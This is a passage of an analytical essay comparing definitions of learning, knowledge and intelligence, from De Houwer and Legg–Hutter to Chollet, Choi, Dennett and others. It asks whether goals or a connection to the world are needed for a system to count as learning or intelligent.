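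De Houwer and Hughes (2023), in *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups*, define learning as a change in how a system behaves toward a stimulus, caused by regularities in the system's environment. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, the psychologist Jan De Houwer explained that he prefers to leave representations out of the definition because different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition based on storage makes them hard to compare.

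Newborn babies close their hands when something touches the palm, and they lose this reflex as they grow. On De Houwer's definition, the loss is learning if repeated touching caused it, but not if the brain would have changed anyway. An experimenter could in principle test this by varying how often babies' palms are touched, without knowing what happens inside the baby. The definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement, so the pianist's wrong note counts as learning.

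A thermostat's behaviour changes all day in response to its environment, but its way of responding doesn't change, because it treats a room at 17 degrees exactly as it did last winter. Muscle growth is harder to exclude from a definition of learning, because repeated lifting enables someone to lift a bar they once had to leave on the floor.

Lövdén and colleagues object that a system can learn something without changing its behaviour. A student may memorise the answers and then miss the exam, and rats seem to learn the layout of a maze before they have any reason to use it. They think De Houwer has defined learned behaviour, which is the product of learning. On this point they follow Burgos, who argued in a 2018 review that behaviour can't define learning because of cases like these. Burgos proposes that learning is a kind of causal interaction between processes in the environment and processes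 inside the system. Under this definition, machines could qualify as learners along with animals, plants and bacteria.

Other definitions count a change as learning only if it comes from experience. That word suggests awareness, which few people would attribute to a computer, so Lövdén and colleagues replace it with "information". In their definition, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties, and so changes both what it could do and how it reacts to that information. Someone who hears for the first time that Paris is the capital of France will react differently on hearing it again. A child who grows taller isn't learning, because growth doesn't depend on outside information in this way.

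Muscles are a borderline case even here. Muscle cells detect tension and respond by growing, and after three months the same weight produces less growth than it did at first. Whether this is learning depends on whether tension counts as information, a term that Lövdén and colleagues admit "opens a can of worms".

| Definition | Memorised answers | Thermostat | Fixed classifier in use | Muscle growth | Useless fact | Wrong note |
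|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Yes, for the same questions | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mitchell, extended to people | Depends on the tasks | No | No | Yes | Depends on the tasks | Depends on the measure |
| Michalski and Ram | Yes | No | No | No | Only with a very broad goal | Only with a very broad goal |
| Doyle | Only if worth remembering | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scott | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
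| De Houwer and Hughes | Yes, once it affects an answer | No | No | Apparently yes | Yes, once it affects an answer | Yes |
| Lövdén and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat meets none of the definitions of learning. It arguably has a goal, at least its designer's, and it is constantly connected to a room whose temperature can show that its last action wasn't enough. So even if learning requires both a goal and a connection to the world, the two are not sufficient.

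The definitions also agree that the classifier learned while its weights were changing and that, in use, it keeps what it learned. But suppose an engineer copies the finished weights onto a second computer. The copy sorts photographs just as well, though it was never trained. Simon's definition counts the copying as learning, because the second computer can now do a task it couldn't do before. Scott disagrees, because copying passes on knowledge and only learning creates it. Whether a system has learned seems to depend partly on its history, but two systems with different histories can know the same things.

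Requiring a goal works poorly in the last three columns. It doesn't exclude muscle growth, since the lifter wants to be stronger and the muscles serve that aim. A requirement that learning involve knowledge, representation or a change of mind does exclude it. Definitions that require a benefit exclude the useless fact and the wrong note, which most people would count as learning. Scott's definition matches ordinary usage in all six cases without mentioning a goal. A defender of the goal requirement could still say that ordinary usage is too generous, but would need a reason other than the fact that learning is usually good for something.

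All three of the goal-free definitions mention the environment, but they require less of it than the world requirement does. In each of them, the environment has to supply information or regularities, but it doesn't have to be able to show that the learner is wrong. A student who memorises answers from a misprinted book and is never corrected has still learned them. Kodelja cites the philosopher Israel Scheffler's point that someone can learn that something is so when it isn't, in which case they come to believe it but not to know it.

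Some learning may not need new information from outside. In Doyle's example, a codebreaker who has the coded message and knows the coding method, the language and enough number theory already has premises that logically imply the original message. Deducing it may be impossibly slow without the key, so finding the key is "really learning something". Lövdén and colleagues would answer that learning by thinking reworks information that originally came from the environment. That is true of the codebreaker, but it means that the connection to the world can be entirely in the past.

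### Bringsjord's argument that machines don't really learn

All these definitions let machines learn. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2018 that machine learning is not "real learning", which they define for mathematics. As Kodelja sets out their view, an agent has really learned a function on the natural numbers only if it

1. understands the function's formal definition,
2. can produce the correct value for every number, and
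3. can prove that those values are correct.

A neural network trained on the squares of the numbers up to 1,000 might give good answers in that range and poor ones for numbers in the millions. It has seen examples but no definition, and it outputs a number without a proof. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that it hasn't learned to square numbers, and they argue that the other forms of machine learning fail for similar reasons. In a later version of the argument, which applies outside mathematics, real learning must produce knowledge, so the learner has to believe something true and have a justification that it can express and others can inspect.

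Kodelja replies that "real learning" can mean either learning as opposed to something that only looks like it, or the highest form of human learning. The three conditions describe the highest form, so a process that falls short of them may still be learning. Bringsjord and colleagues find no real learning in conditioning or in learning by observation, which psychologists study as kinds of learning and which account for much of what animals learn.

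Kodelja's own test case is rote learning. One version of Samuel's checkers program saved the board positions it met, together with their scores. It soon imitated master play in the opening but was always poor in the middle game. If a pupil who learns by rote is learning, it is hard to see why this program wasn't. Anyone who replies that the pupil at least understands what is going on is making understanding the requirement, and conceding that storing and using the positions would otherwise be enough. The conditions also exclude some of what people do, since under them a ten-year-old who can square any number correctly but has never seen a proof hasn't really learned squaring.

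The argument was about the machine learning of its time. Language models now write proofs that a computer can check, so requiring a proof no longer rules out all machines. People still dispute whether the models understand the definitions they use.

The three conditions include neither a goal nor an environment. An agent could meet all of them without having any use for square numbers or needing correction from anything outside mathematics. So someone who thinks ordinary definitions of learning are far too lenient can adopt a strict standard without requiring a goal or an environment.

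### Looking for knowledge in a physical system

Scott's definition does well partly because it relies on the idea of a retrievable representation, which is hard to define precisely. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) tried to find a physical definition of something close to it. He asked how to test a claim that knowledge is building up in a particular region of a sealed container, without assuming in advance which parts of the container are agents, computers or beliefs. The practical aim was to find out what an AI system knows without trusting its answers. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might want to switch it off if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, but would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people.

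The first serious candidate was mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight compartments, and a computer with a camera finds it and records where it is. Let X be the object's position and M the state of the computer's memory. The entropy H of each is the number of yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to pin it down. Then

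I(X; M) = H(X) + H(M) − H(X, M)

Before the search the memory is always blank, so the mutual information is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 bits. Afterwards the memory has eight equally likely states, each matching one position, and the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. If the camera could only distinguish the left four compartments from the right four, the mutual information would be 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit. The calculation works whatever code the computer uses, and it does not involve a goal.

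But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's casing and disturbs its atoms in a pattern that depends on where the object is. The casing may therefore hold as much information about the object as the memory does. In the same way, a rock orbiting the Earth collects traces of human affairs. One reader pointed out that other, unknown influences also disturb the atoms and could scramble the traces. Adding an unrecorded coin flip to a secret bit, for example, can hide the bit completely. But somebody who knew the other influences could undo the scrambling, so how much an examiner can learn from the casing depends on what the examiner already knows.

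A video camera raises a different problem because it collects an enormous amount of information without understanding any of it. Mutual information can't measure this missing understanding, because calculating something from a recording never adds information about the world that the recording didn't contain. If Kepler worked only from Brahe's records, his laws contained no more information about the planets' past positions than the records did, even though the laws are what we would call understanding.

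Another reader defended plain mutual information by accepting that the rock has knowledge. Described atom by atom, the rock contains a record of human affairs, but describing it as an ordinary object omits the atomic detail and leaves only such things as its composition and larger cracks. The rock lacks actionable knowledge, which the reader defined as a representation simple enough for an agent to act on fairly easily. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. If someone carved the moon's position into a piece of wood every night, the carvings would be simple but not actionable in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is.

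Flint then considered defining knowledge as whatever produces effective goal-directed action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* compares three self-driving go-karts. The first uses a camera to plan for each turn. The second drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects itself and carries on. The third drives like the second but records all its sensor data on a hard drive.

One test measures a system's knowledge of a situation by how much worse it performs after a sudden switch to a new situation than if it had started there. If a right turn were replaced with a left one just as each kart entered it, the kart that plans would already be committed to going right, so it would take the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. The other two would bump their way round as usual. By this test, the planning kart has knowledge of the turn, and the recording kart has no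 more than the one without a recorder, however much data it has stored.

The test fails in the case of a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. No action depended on the chart, so no switch could have harmed performance. But a visitor aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and it would be strange to say that the map contained no knowledge. Flint concluded that a definition should either recognise knowledge that nobody uses or come with an explanation of why it can't.

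A reader of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* noticed that the same reasoning applies to the recording kart, because someone could recover the hard drive and find accurate data about the track. The chart and the drive differ mainly in how much work it takes to use them to decide where to steer. This suggests separating how much knowledge a thing contains from how easily a particular agent can access it.

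One proposal includes that agent in the definition. It says that a chart contains knowledge of a coast that is accessible to a navigator to the extent that she can adjust her course to the coast's shape by looking at the chart instead of the coast. Ten thousand hours of film shot from ships would also contain such knowledge, but it would be less accessible, because she would have to watch the film and work out the coastline before she could steer by it. The casing and the rock contain almost nothing that an ordinary navigator could use.

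The proposal's author saw a problem with the case of a navigator on the other side of the world, who has no reason to consult the chart unless we give her a different destination. The natural fix is to count information as knowledge if it would help with some possible goal, whether or not anyone has that goal. Another reader similarly suggested keeping mutual information as the basic kind of knowledge and calling it accessible, relative to a goal, when it makes a system better able to achieve that goal.

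This repair lets the sunken chart count as knowledge, but it makes the goal requirement very weak. A possible goal needn't belong to anyone, and almost any fact would serve some possible goal, even the day of the week on which Scott was born. Whether something counts as knowledge then depends mostly on how easily an agent could extract the information. If the definition instead requires a goal that someone actually has, the chart stops being knowledge as soon as nobody wants to sail that coast.

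## Definitions of intelligence with and without goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton uses the same definition. Unlike Scott's definition of learning, it mentions a goal, and it ties success to a world.

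McCarthy didn't think his definition settled much. When the questioner in his question-and-answer article asks for a solid definition that doesn't rely on comparison with humans, he replies "Not yet", because nobody can say in general which kinds of computation we want to call intelligent. His definition also leaves open which goals count and how to compare systems that achieve different goals.

### Scoring an agent in every environment

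In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to fill both gaps with a formula. They started from psychologists' definitions and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

They took their framework from reinforcement learning. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually learn this and change its guess.

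The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which the formula treats purely as a policy.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
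- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten bits to describe counts for 1/1,024. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent people favour simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

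They average over environments because success in any one of them can be luck. For example, a man might lay twenty $10 notes on a table, point to each in turn and ask "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note any sensible person would be saying yes, but the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

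The averaging gives specialized programs low scores. Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else, and chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

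### Goals without an owner

The reward in this measure comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter wanted to be able to give an agent any goal, but they couldn't assume that it understands language. Even a dog can't follow an explanation of its goal. So they borrowed the animal trainer's method of rewarding some results and not others. They set an agent a goal by putting it in an environment that rewards it for achieving that goal.

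Legg and Hutter's measure requires goals, but it doesn't require the agent to have any. The agent doesn't have to want the reward, or even notice it. The agent, π, can be anything, including a program that prints the digits of √e whatever happens. That program gets a score because some environments happen to reward those digits.

An agent with fixed goals of its own is at a disadvantage. Suppose a brilliant chess program always plays to win. A description of chess that rewards losses need be no longer than one that rewards wins, so the two environments can have equal weight. The program scores 1 in the environment that rewards wins and 0 in the other. A beginner that wins one game in ten, but responds to the reward and can lose on purpose, scores 0.1 and 1, which gives it the higher total.

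The extreme case is an agent that tries to collect as little reward as possible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, observe that getting a very low score is just as hard as getting a very high one, because reversing all the rewards turns the worst agent into the best. Most people would say that the lowest-scoring agent is as intelligent as the highest-scoring one but has the opposite aim, and that the measure fails to separate how well an agent can pursue goals from whether it pursues the goal the examiner rewards.

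Legg and Hutter give a practical reason for including goals. They concede that an agent with no objective could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This supports only the claim that goals are needed to measure intelligence. Their argument also seems too strong, since the program that predicts rain from a barometer could print its forecasts, and we could check their accuracy even though the program had no objective.

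They had some reservations about putting the reward in the environment, either. The universe doesn't define rewards for particular agents, and the pain of touching a hot stove is in the person who touches it. But, like Russell and Norvig, they wanted to keep the standard of success out of the agent's control. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they included it in the environment for convenience. The goal system might be a human examiner or part of an animal's brain without changing the formula.

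### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of one bit and two bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Agent B earns 0.3 and 0.9.

A: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.1) = 0.475

B: (1/2 × 0.3) + (1/4 × 0.9) = 0.375

A is more intelligent. But the length of a description depends on the language, and a different reference machine might have a short built-in command for the second environment and none for the first. If that swaps the weights, the totals become

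A: (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/2 × 0.1) = 0.275

B: (1/4 × 0.3) + (1/2 × 0.9) = 0.525

and B is more intelligent, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, acknowledged that a change of machine could alter agents' relative intelligence. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as both machines were simple. This expectation has some support, because a program of fixed length can translate between any two such machines, so the complexity of an environment never changes by more than that length. If the task is only to predict a sequence, a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, which stops mattering in the long run. But in the example, a one-bit difference reversed the ranking.

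Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score by almost the full range of the scale. For any agent, there is an environment in which its first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. A suitable reference machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999. The agent then scores at most 0.001, however well it does everywhere else, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This is true even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

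AIXI can fail to recover from a bad starting point. It begins with beliefs about which environment it is in, and these also depend on a reference machine. A bad machine can make it nearly certain that departing from some routine would end all reward forever. Only departing from the routine could show that this belief is false, because while AIXI keeps to the routine, it observes the same things whether or not the danger is real. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it could go on getting one in three right when random guesses would get half.

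The obvious remedy, banning contrived machines, requires a test for which machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another. It failed because the mathematical object he was looking for does not exist. Someone could instead allow only machines that translate easily into a trusted one, but the choice of trusted machine would then matter in the same way.

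Legg and Hutter included every computable goal to avoid choosing among them. But because the rewards are part of the environments, anyone who weights the environments also decides how much each goal counts. When the only tasks were predicting rain and tides, a program that got 95% on both beat its rivals under any weighting. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another under every weighting of all computable environments. For any agent, some environment gives high reward for acting exactly as that agent does and low reward for acting differently.

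The way mushrooms grow determined which mushroom predictor was better. Facts about the world could also help determine which environments an agent is likely to meet, but they don't seem able to determine whether winning at chess should earn a point and losing none. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then someone has to decide which goals matter more in order to compare two agents that are good at different things.

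### Competence and the body

Another objection is that achieving goals is a sign of competence, and intelligence is only one ingredient of competence. A woman who loses the use of her legs can achieve fewer goals than before, but she is no less intelligent. A company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, partly because it has more people. In the extreme case, an agent that directly controlled every part of its environment could put everything where it wanted without looking, so it would be perfectly competent but need hardly any intelligence.

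McCarthy's definition allows for this by counting only "the computational part" of the ability, though it gives no way to separate that part from the rest. Legg and Hutter's formula allows for it too, because the agent in their framework is only a rule for choosing actions, and its body can count as part of the environment. Losing the use of her legs changes the woman's environment but not the rule, so her score, which is a sum over all environments, stays the same. Real tests cover only a few environments, however, so the same program will seem cleverer in a robot with better hands.

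The objection is harder to answer when the competence comes from built-in knowledge. If a system already has everything it needs for its environment, and nothing unexpected happens, the ability to learn doesn't change what it achieves. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter respond that how an agent works doesn't matter as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. But if intelligence is the ability to become competent, the table is competent without being intelligent, though the people who compiled it were intelligent.

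### Learning quickly

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of this kind, describing intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). The measure accounts for what the system knew to begin with, how much experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Suppose two programs are equally good at chess, but one began with a library of openings and played a million games, while the other began with only the rules and played a hundred. On Chollet's definition, the second is much more intelligent. Block's table has no intelligence on this definition because it never acquires a skill.

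This definition doesn't mention goals, but a skill requires a standard for doing a task well, and somebody has to choose the scope of tasks. If one learner learns card games faster and another learns languages faster, their ranking depends on the mix of tasks, as it did for the programs that predicted rain and tides. Chollet thinks researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, so he limits the scope to tasks that people can do.

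The learner itself still doesn't need a goal. We could compare how many photographs two image classifiers need to reach 90% accuracy, even though neither has a goal on Butlin's theory.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, like Chollet's emphasis on learning but object to the word "general". They argue that human intelligence seems general only because people don't notice the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a computer program that isn't especially hard to write. They propose that AI research aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. A system with this could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and also learn tasks beyond human abilities, provided those tasks "have utility". They would measure progress by how fast a system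 acquires new skills.

This definition explicitly includes a goal again, through its condition about utility, which is meant to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define utility, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and they consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But when two systems quickly learn different things, that choice determines which counts as more adaptable. Utility here means utility to people, so the system itself again doesn't need to have this goal.

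They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in such a vast range of environments. That is a good reason for engineers not to aim for the maximum score, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Legg and Hutter's measure already rewards fast learning, because an agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in and usually misses out on reward while it finds out.

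### Counting outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further and tries to do without rewards altogether. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

C(S) is the length in bits of a complete description of the system, including any data it stores. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other.

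Numbers below 100 can be multiplied with a table of all the answers or with the method children learn at school. There are 10,000 pairs of such numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is about 13.3. Choi estimates that the table takes about 70,000 bits, which gives a density of 13.3/70,000, or about 0.0002. The school method needs only a ten-by-ten table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits, so its density is about 0.017. The full table has to grow to handle longer numbers, while the school method stays the same. In Choi's terms, a system knows a domain if the number of its independent outputs grows without limit while its description stays the same length. The difference between the full table and the school method is much like that between LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

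A river scores close to zero because anyone who knows how it responds to one slope can predict how it will respond to another. The formula therefore excludes the river without referring to a goal. Choi replies to the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the formula measures the capacity that makes it possible to achieve them, "without requiring goals to be specified".

Choi writes that the definition makes no reference to correctness, so a system that generalises wrongly is badly calibrated but not unintelligent. However, Choi also appeals to correctness to show what is wrong with a truly random source, which Choi accepts technically meets the criterion because it has a short description and an endless supply of independent outputs. Correctness is relative to a domain, which may be arithmetic or the judgement of an evaluator. If a program always gives an answer one higher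 than the product of two numbers, we have to know whether it is meant to multiply, or to multiply and add one, before we can call it wrong.

Requiring that the same input always produce the same output might exclude the random source without mentioning correctness, but it would not exclude a program that repeats whatever one types. That program has a very short description, its outputs are as independent as its inputs, and it never makes a mistake, so by the formula it should be denser than the program that multiplies. Requiring a program to do some work on the input doesn't help much, because it could scramble the digits by an elaborate fixed rule. Perhaps the scrambler seems unintelligent because nobody has a use for its outputs, or because they correspond to nothing except its own rule. Multiplication is both useful and true to facts about numbers, so comparing it with the scrambler doesn't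 show which property matters.

In Choi's account of how a knowing system works, a "goal" is only a condition for stopping, which a kettle that switches itself off also has. The system checks at each step whether it has reached its goal. For example, a man multiplying 3 by 4 through repeated addition stops once his counter reads 4.

Definitions based on prediction face a similar problem. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition and sees merit in defining intelligence as the ability to predict, but argues that this doesn't explain how predictions relate to behaviour or benefits. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. A program that forecasts rain and does nothing about it would show only the first of these abilities. The second requires that things can go better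 or worse for someone, which brings back something very like a goal.

Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition of this kind can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for science. Chen therefore doesn't claim to have discovered what intelligence really is. Carnap's example was "fish", which included whales until zoologists adopted a narrower concept that was more useful to them. If Chen is right that a definition mentioning benefit works better for comparing people with AI systems, that is a reason to use it, but the forecasting program could still be intelligent in another reasonable sense of the word.

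### Whether intelligence requires grounding

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an intelligent system needs a connection to something outside itself but not a body. They use "grounding" to mean the consistent, causal connection between symbols and things beyond them that gives the symbols meaning.

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
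2. Motivation requires telling good states from bad ones. Symbols by themselves are in no order of preference, so their values have to come from grounding.
3. Prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns.
4. Understanding cause and effect requires acting and seeing what changes, in an environment with consistent rules.
5. Learning from experience requires telling good states from bad ones, which again takes grounding, and finding a way to the better ones, which reinforcement learning programs can already do.
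6. None of these abilities requires a body, but all except prediction require grounding. So intelligence requires grounding and not a body.

Ma and Narayanan argue fairly convincingly that intelligence doesn't require a body. They imagine a language model on a server with internet access, files to use as memory and a helpful human who sets it a sum of money to earn by a deadline. The model could sell corrections to other people's code, see which kinds of work pay best and do more of those. It would need neither a body nor goals of its own choosing to do this. They say that even an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

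Ma and Narayanan's argument about grounding has a gap. They chose their four abilities by arguing that an agent with all of them would satisfy five established definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's. That would make the four abilities together enough for intelligence, but it wouldn't make each of them necessary. To address this, they add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but this doesn't rule out an intelligent agent that has prediction and some other ability that needs no grounding. And if the four abilities are necessary by definition, then the goal requirement is an assumption of the argument, because motivation is one of them.

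The fourth step is doubtful as a claim about each learner. A doctor can learn from published trials that a drug lowers blood pressure without ever giving it to anyone, though someone had to give people the drug and see what happened.

The goal requirement depends most on the claim that only grounding can separate good states from bad, and that claim seems to be wrong. A program told to prefer longer strings of symbols to shorter ones would have a complete ranking of strings, even if none of them meant anything. Ma and Narayanan cite programs that mastered chess and Go as examples of learning without a body, and those programs got their standard of success from the rules of the game. If such rules count as grounding, then so do the rules of any made-up symbol game, and grounding is very easy to get. If they don't count, then the programs learned to tell good positions from bad ones without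 grounding.

Grounding isn't enough to separate good from bad, either. A thermometer's reading depends consistently and causally on the temperature, but it doesn't show whether 19 degrees is good. A farmer and a holidaymaker can both know what "rain" refers to and still disagree about whether they want any. Even in Ma and Narayanan's example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between answers supply the ranking.

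The second and fifth steps support a different conclusion from Ma and Narayanan's. Learning from success and failure requires some ranking of outcomes, which is closer to the goal requirement than to the world requirement. But this conclusion follows from their definition of learning from experience as change "in pursuit of a goal". It doesn't cover learning without a goal, such as when someone finds out from experience what day it is but has no particular use for the information.

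## What it takes for a system to have goals of its own

A strict version of the goal requirement needs a way to tell which goals belong to the system itself. People have goals of their own and rivers don't, but four cases in between are harder to classify: a thermostat, a chess program, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and a language-model agent. The last is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, until it finishes a task.

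### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. You can work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. You can assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, though, you have to go back to physics. Or you can adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

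For most people, the intentional stance is the only practical way to predict a chess computer. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, and an opponent who assumes that the computer wants to win can ignore the rest. The stance also works on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. It even works a little on thermostats. Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

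This account seems to count too many things as having goals. We could say that Dennett's lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett excludes the lectern because the desire adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up a desire to fit. But an engineer doesn't need goals to predict a thermostat either, and Martians with a perfect grasp of physics might not need them to predict us.

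Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians could predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market, and a Martian who tracked only particles wouldn't see what those ways had in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but Dennett holds that whether it would succeed is "perfectly objective".

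Sutton leaves out this objective part. In *The Definition of Intelligence*, a short 2016 note, he borrows Dennett's idea of a stance and concludes that having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer, not really a property of the system. A system has a goal for an observer who finds it easier to understand through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat has a goal for the homeowner but not for the person repairing it. A weak player may do best to assume that a chess program is trying to checkmate them, while its programmer can follow the code and perhaps use it to beat the program.

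Dennett had tried to discourage this reading. He thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer to one observer but not at all to a cleverer one. Sutton's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals has the same problem. The chess program doesn't change when its programmer learns to predict it, yet to the programmer it would no longer have a goal, and so presumably no intelligence.

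Sutton's 2016 definition is also hard to reconcile with his later claim to Patel that next-token prediction is not a goal. Under the 2016 definition, it is a goal for anyone who finds that treating it as one is the most useful way to understand the model. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks treating it as a goal is the best way to predict sufficiently complex pretrained models.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a stricter test. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of those episodes and nothing else. The episodes belong together because each time the animal wanted food and did what it thought would provide it. A thermostat seems to fail this test because one simple mechanism covers everything it does. A language-model agent that fails to book a train on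 one website, tries a second and then drafts an email to the station would pass. A bacterium might fail if it always finds sugar by the same chemical route.

On Dennett's theory, a system needs a rich connection to the world to have a definite goal. Even if a thermostat has a goal, it is hard to say what the goal is, because very little about the device has to do with heat. Wired up differently, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we add an eye that can detect people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and makes it more reasonable to say that it wants this room to be warm.

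### What the observer has to choose

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without first making some choices. In their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Judging whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a choice, and the four choices together make up a reference frame.

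A system's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A thermostat could be just the device on the wall, the device and the boiler, or both of these and the homeowner who sets the dial. A language-model agent could be the model's weights alone, or the weights with their instructions, memory files and tools.

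A bird is the source of its own flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own fall. Showing this difference requires a causal model, and someone has to choose the model's variables. In some cases, a system qualifies as an agent under one plausible choice but not under another.

**What counts as a meaningful goal.** Almost any system can be described as having a goal if the goal is chosen to match what the system already does. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises in mathematical form when researchers try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits whatever the system does, because no other behaviour would have earned more. Researchers need a further principle, such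 as a preference for simple explanations, to rule this out.

Whether a chess program with a fixed rule adapts depends on the definition of adapting. The program makes different moves in different positions, so it adapts if any change in its output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible guide. "Arbitrary" is probably too strong. A car's speed also depends on what you measure it against, but that doesn't make speed a matter of taste. And some frames are plainly worse than others, such as one that treats a rock as wanting to convince people, which doesn't help anyone predict anything new about the rock.

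The boundary causes more trouble for the idea of a system's *own* goal. The thermostat's goal came from somebody else if the homeowner is outside the boundary, but it is the system's own if the homeowner is inside, even when nothing about the thermostat or the homeowner has changed.

### Goals that come from a history of learning

Butlin looks for goals in how a system came to behave as it does. He builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought that only learning could turn behaviour into action. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets Dretske's three conditions:

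1. Some state of the bird's visual system goes with the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
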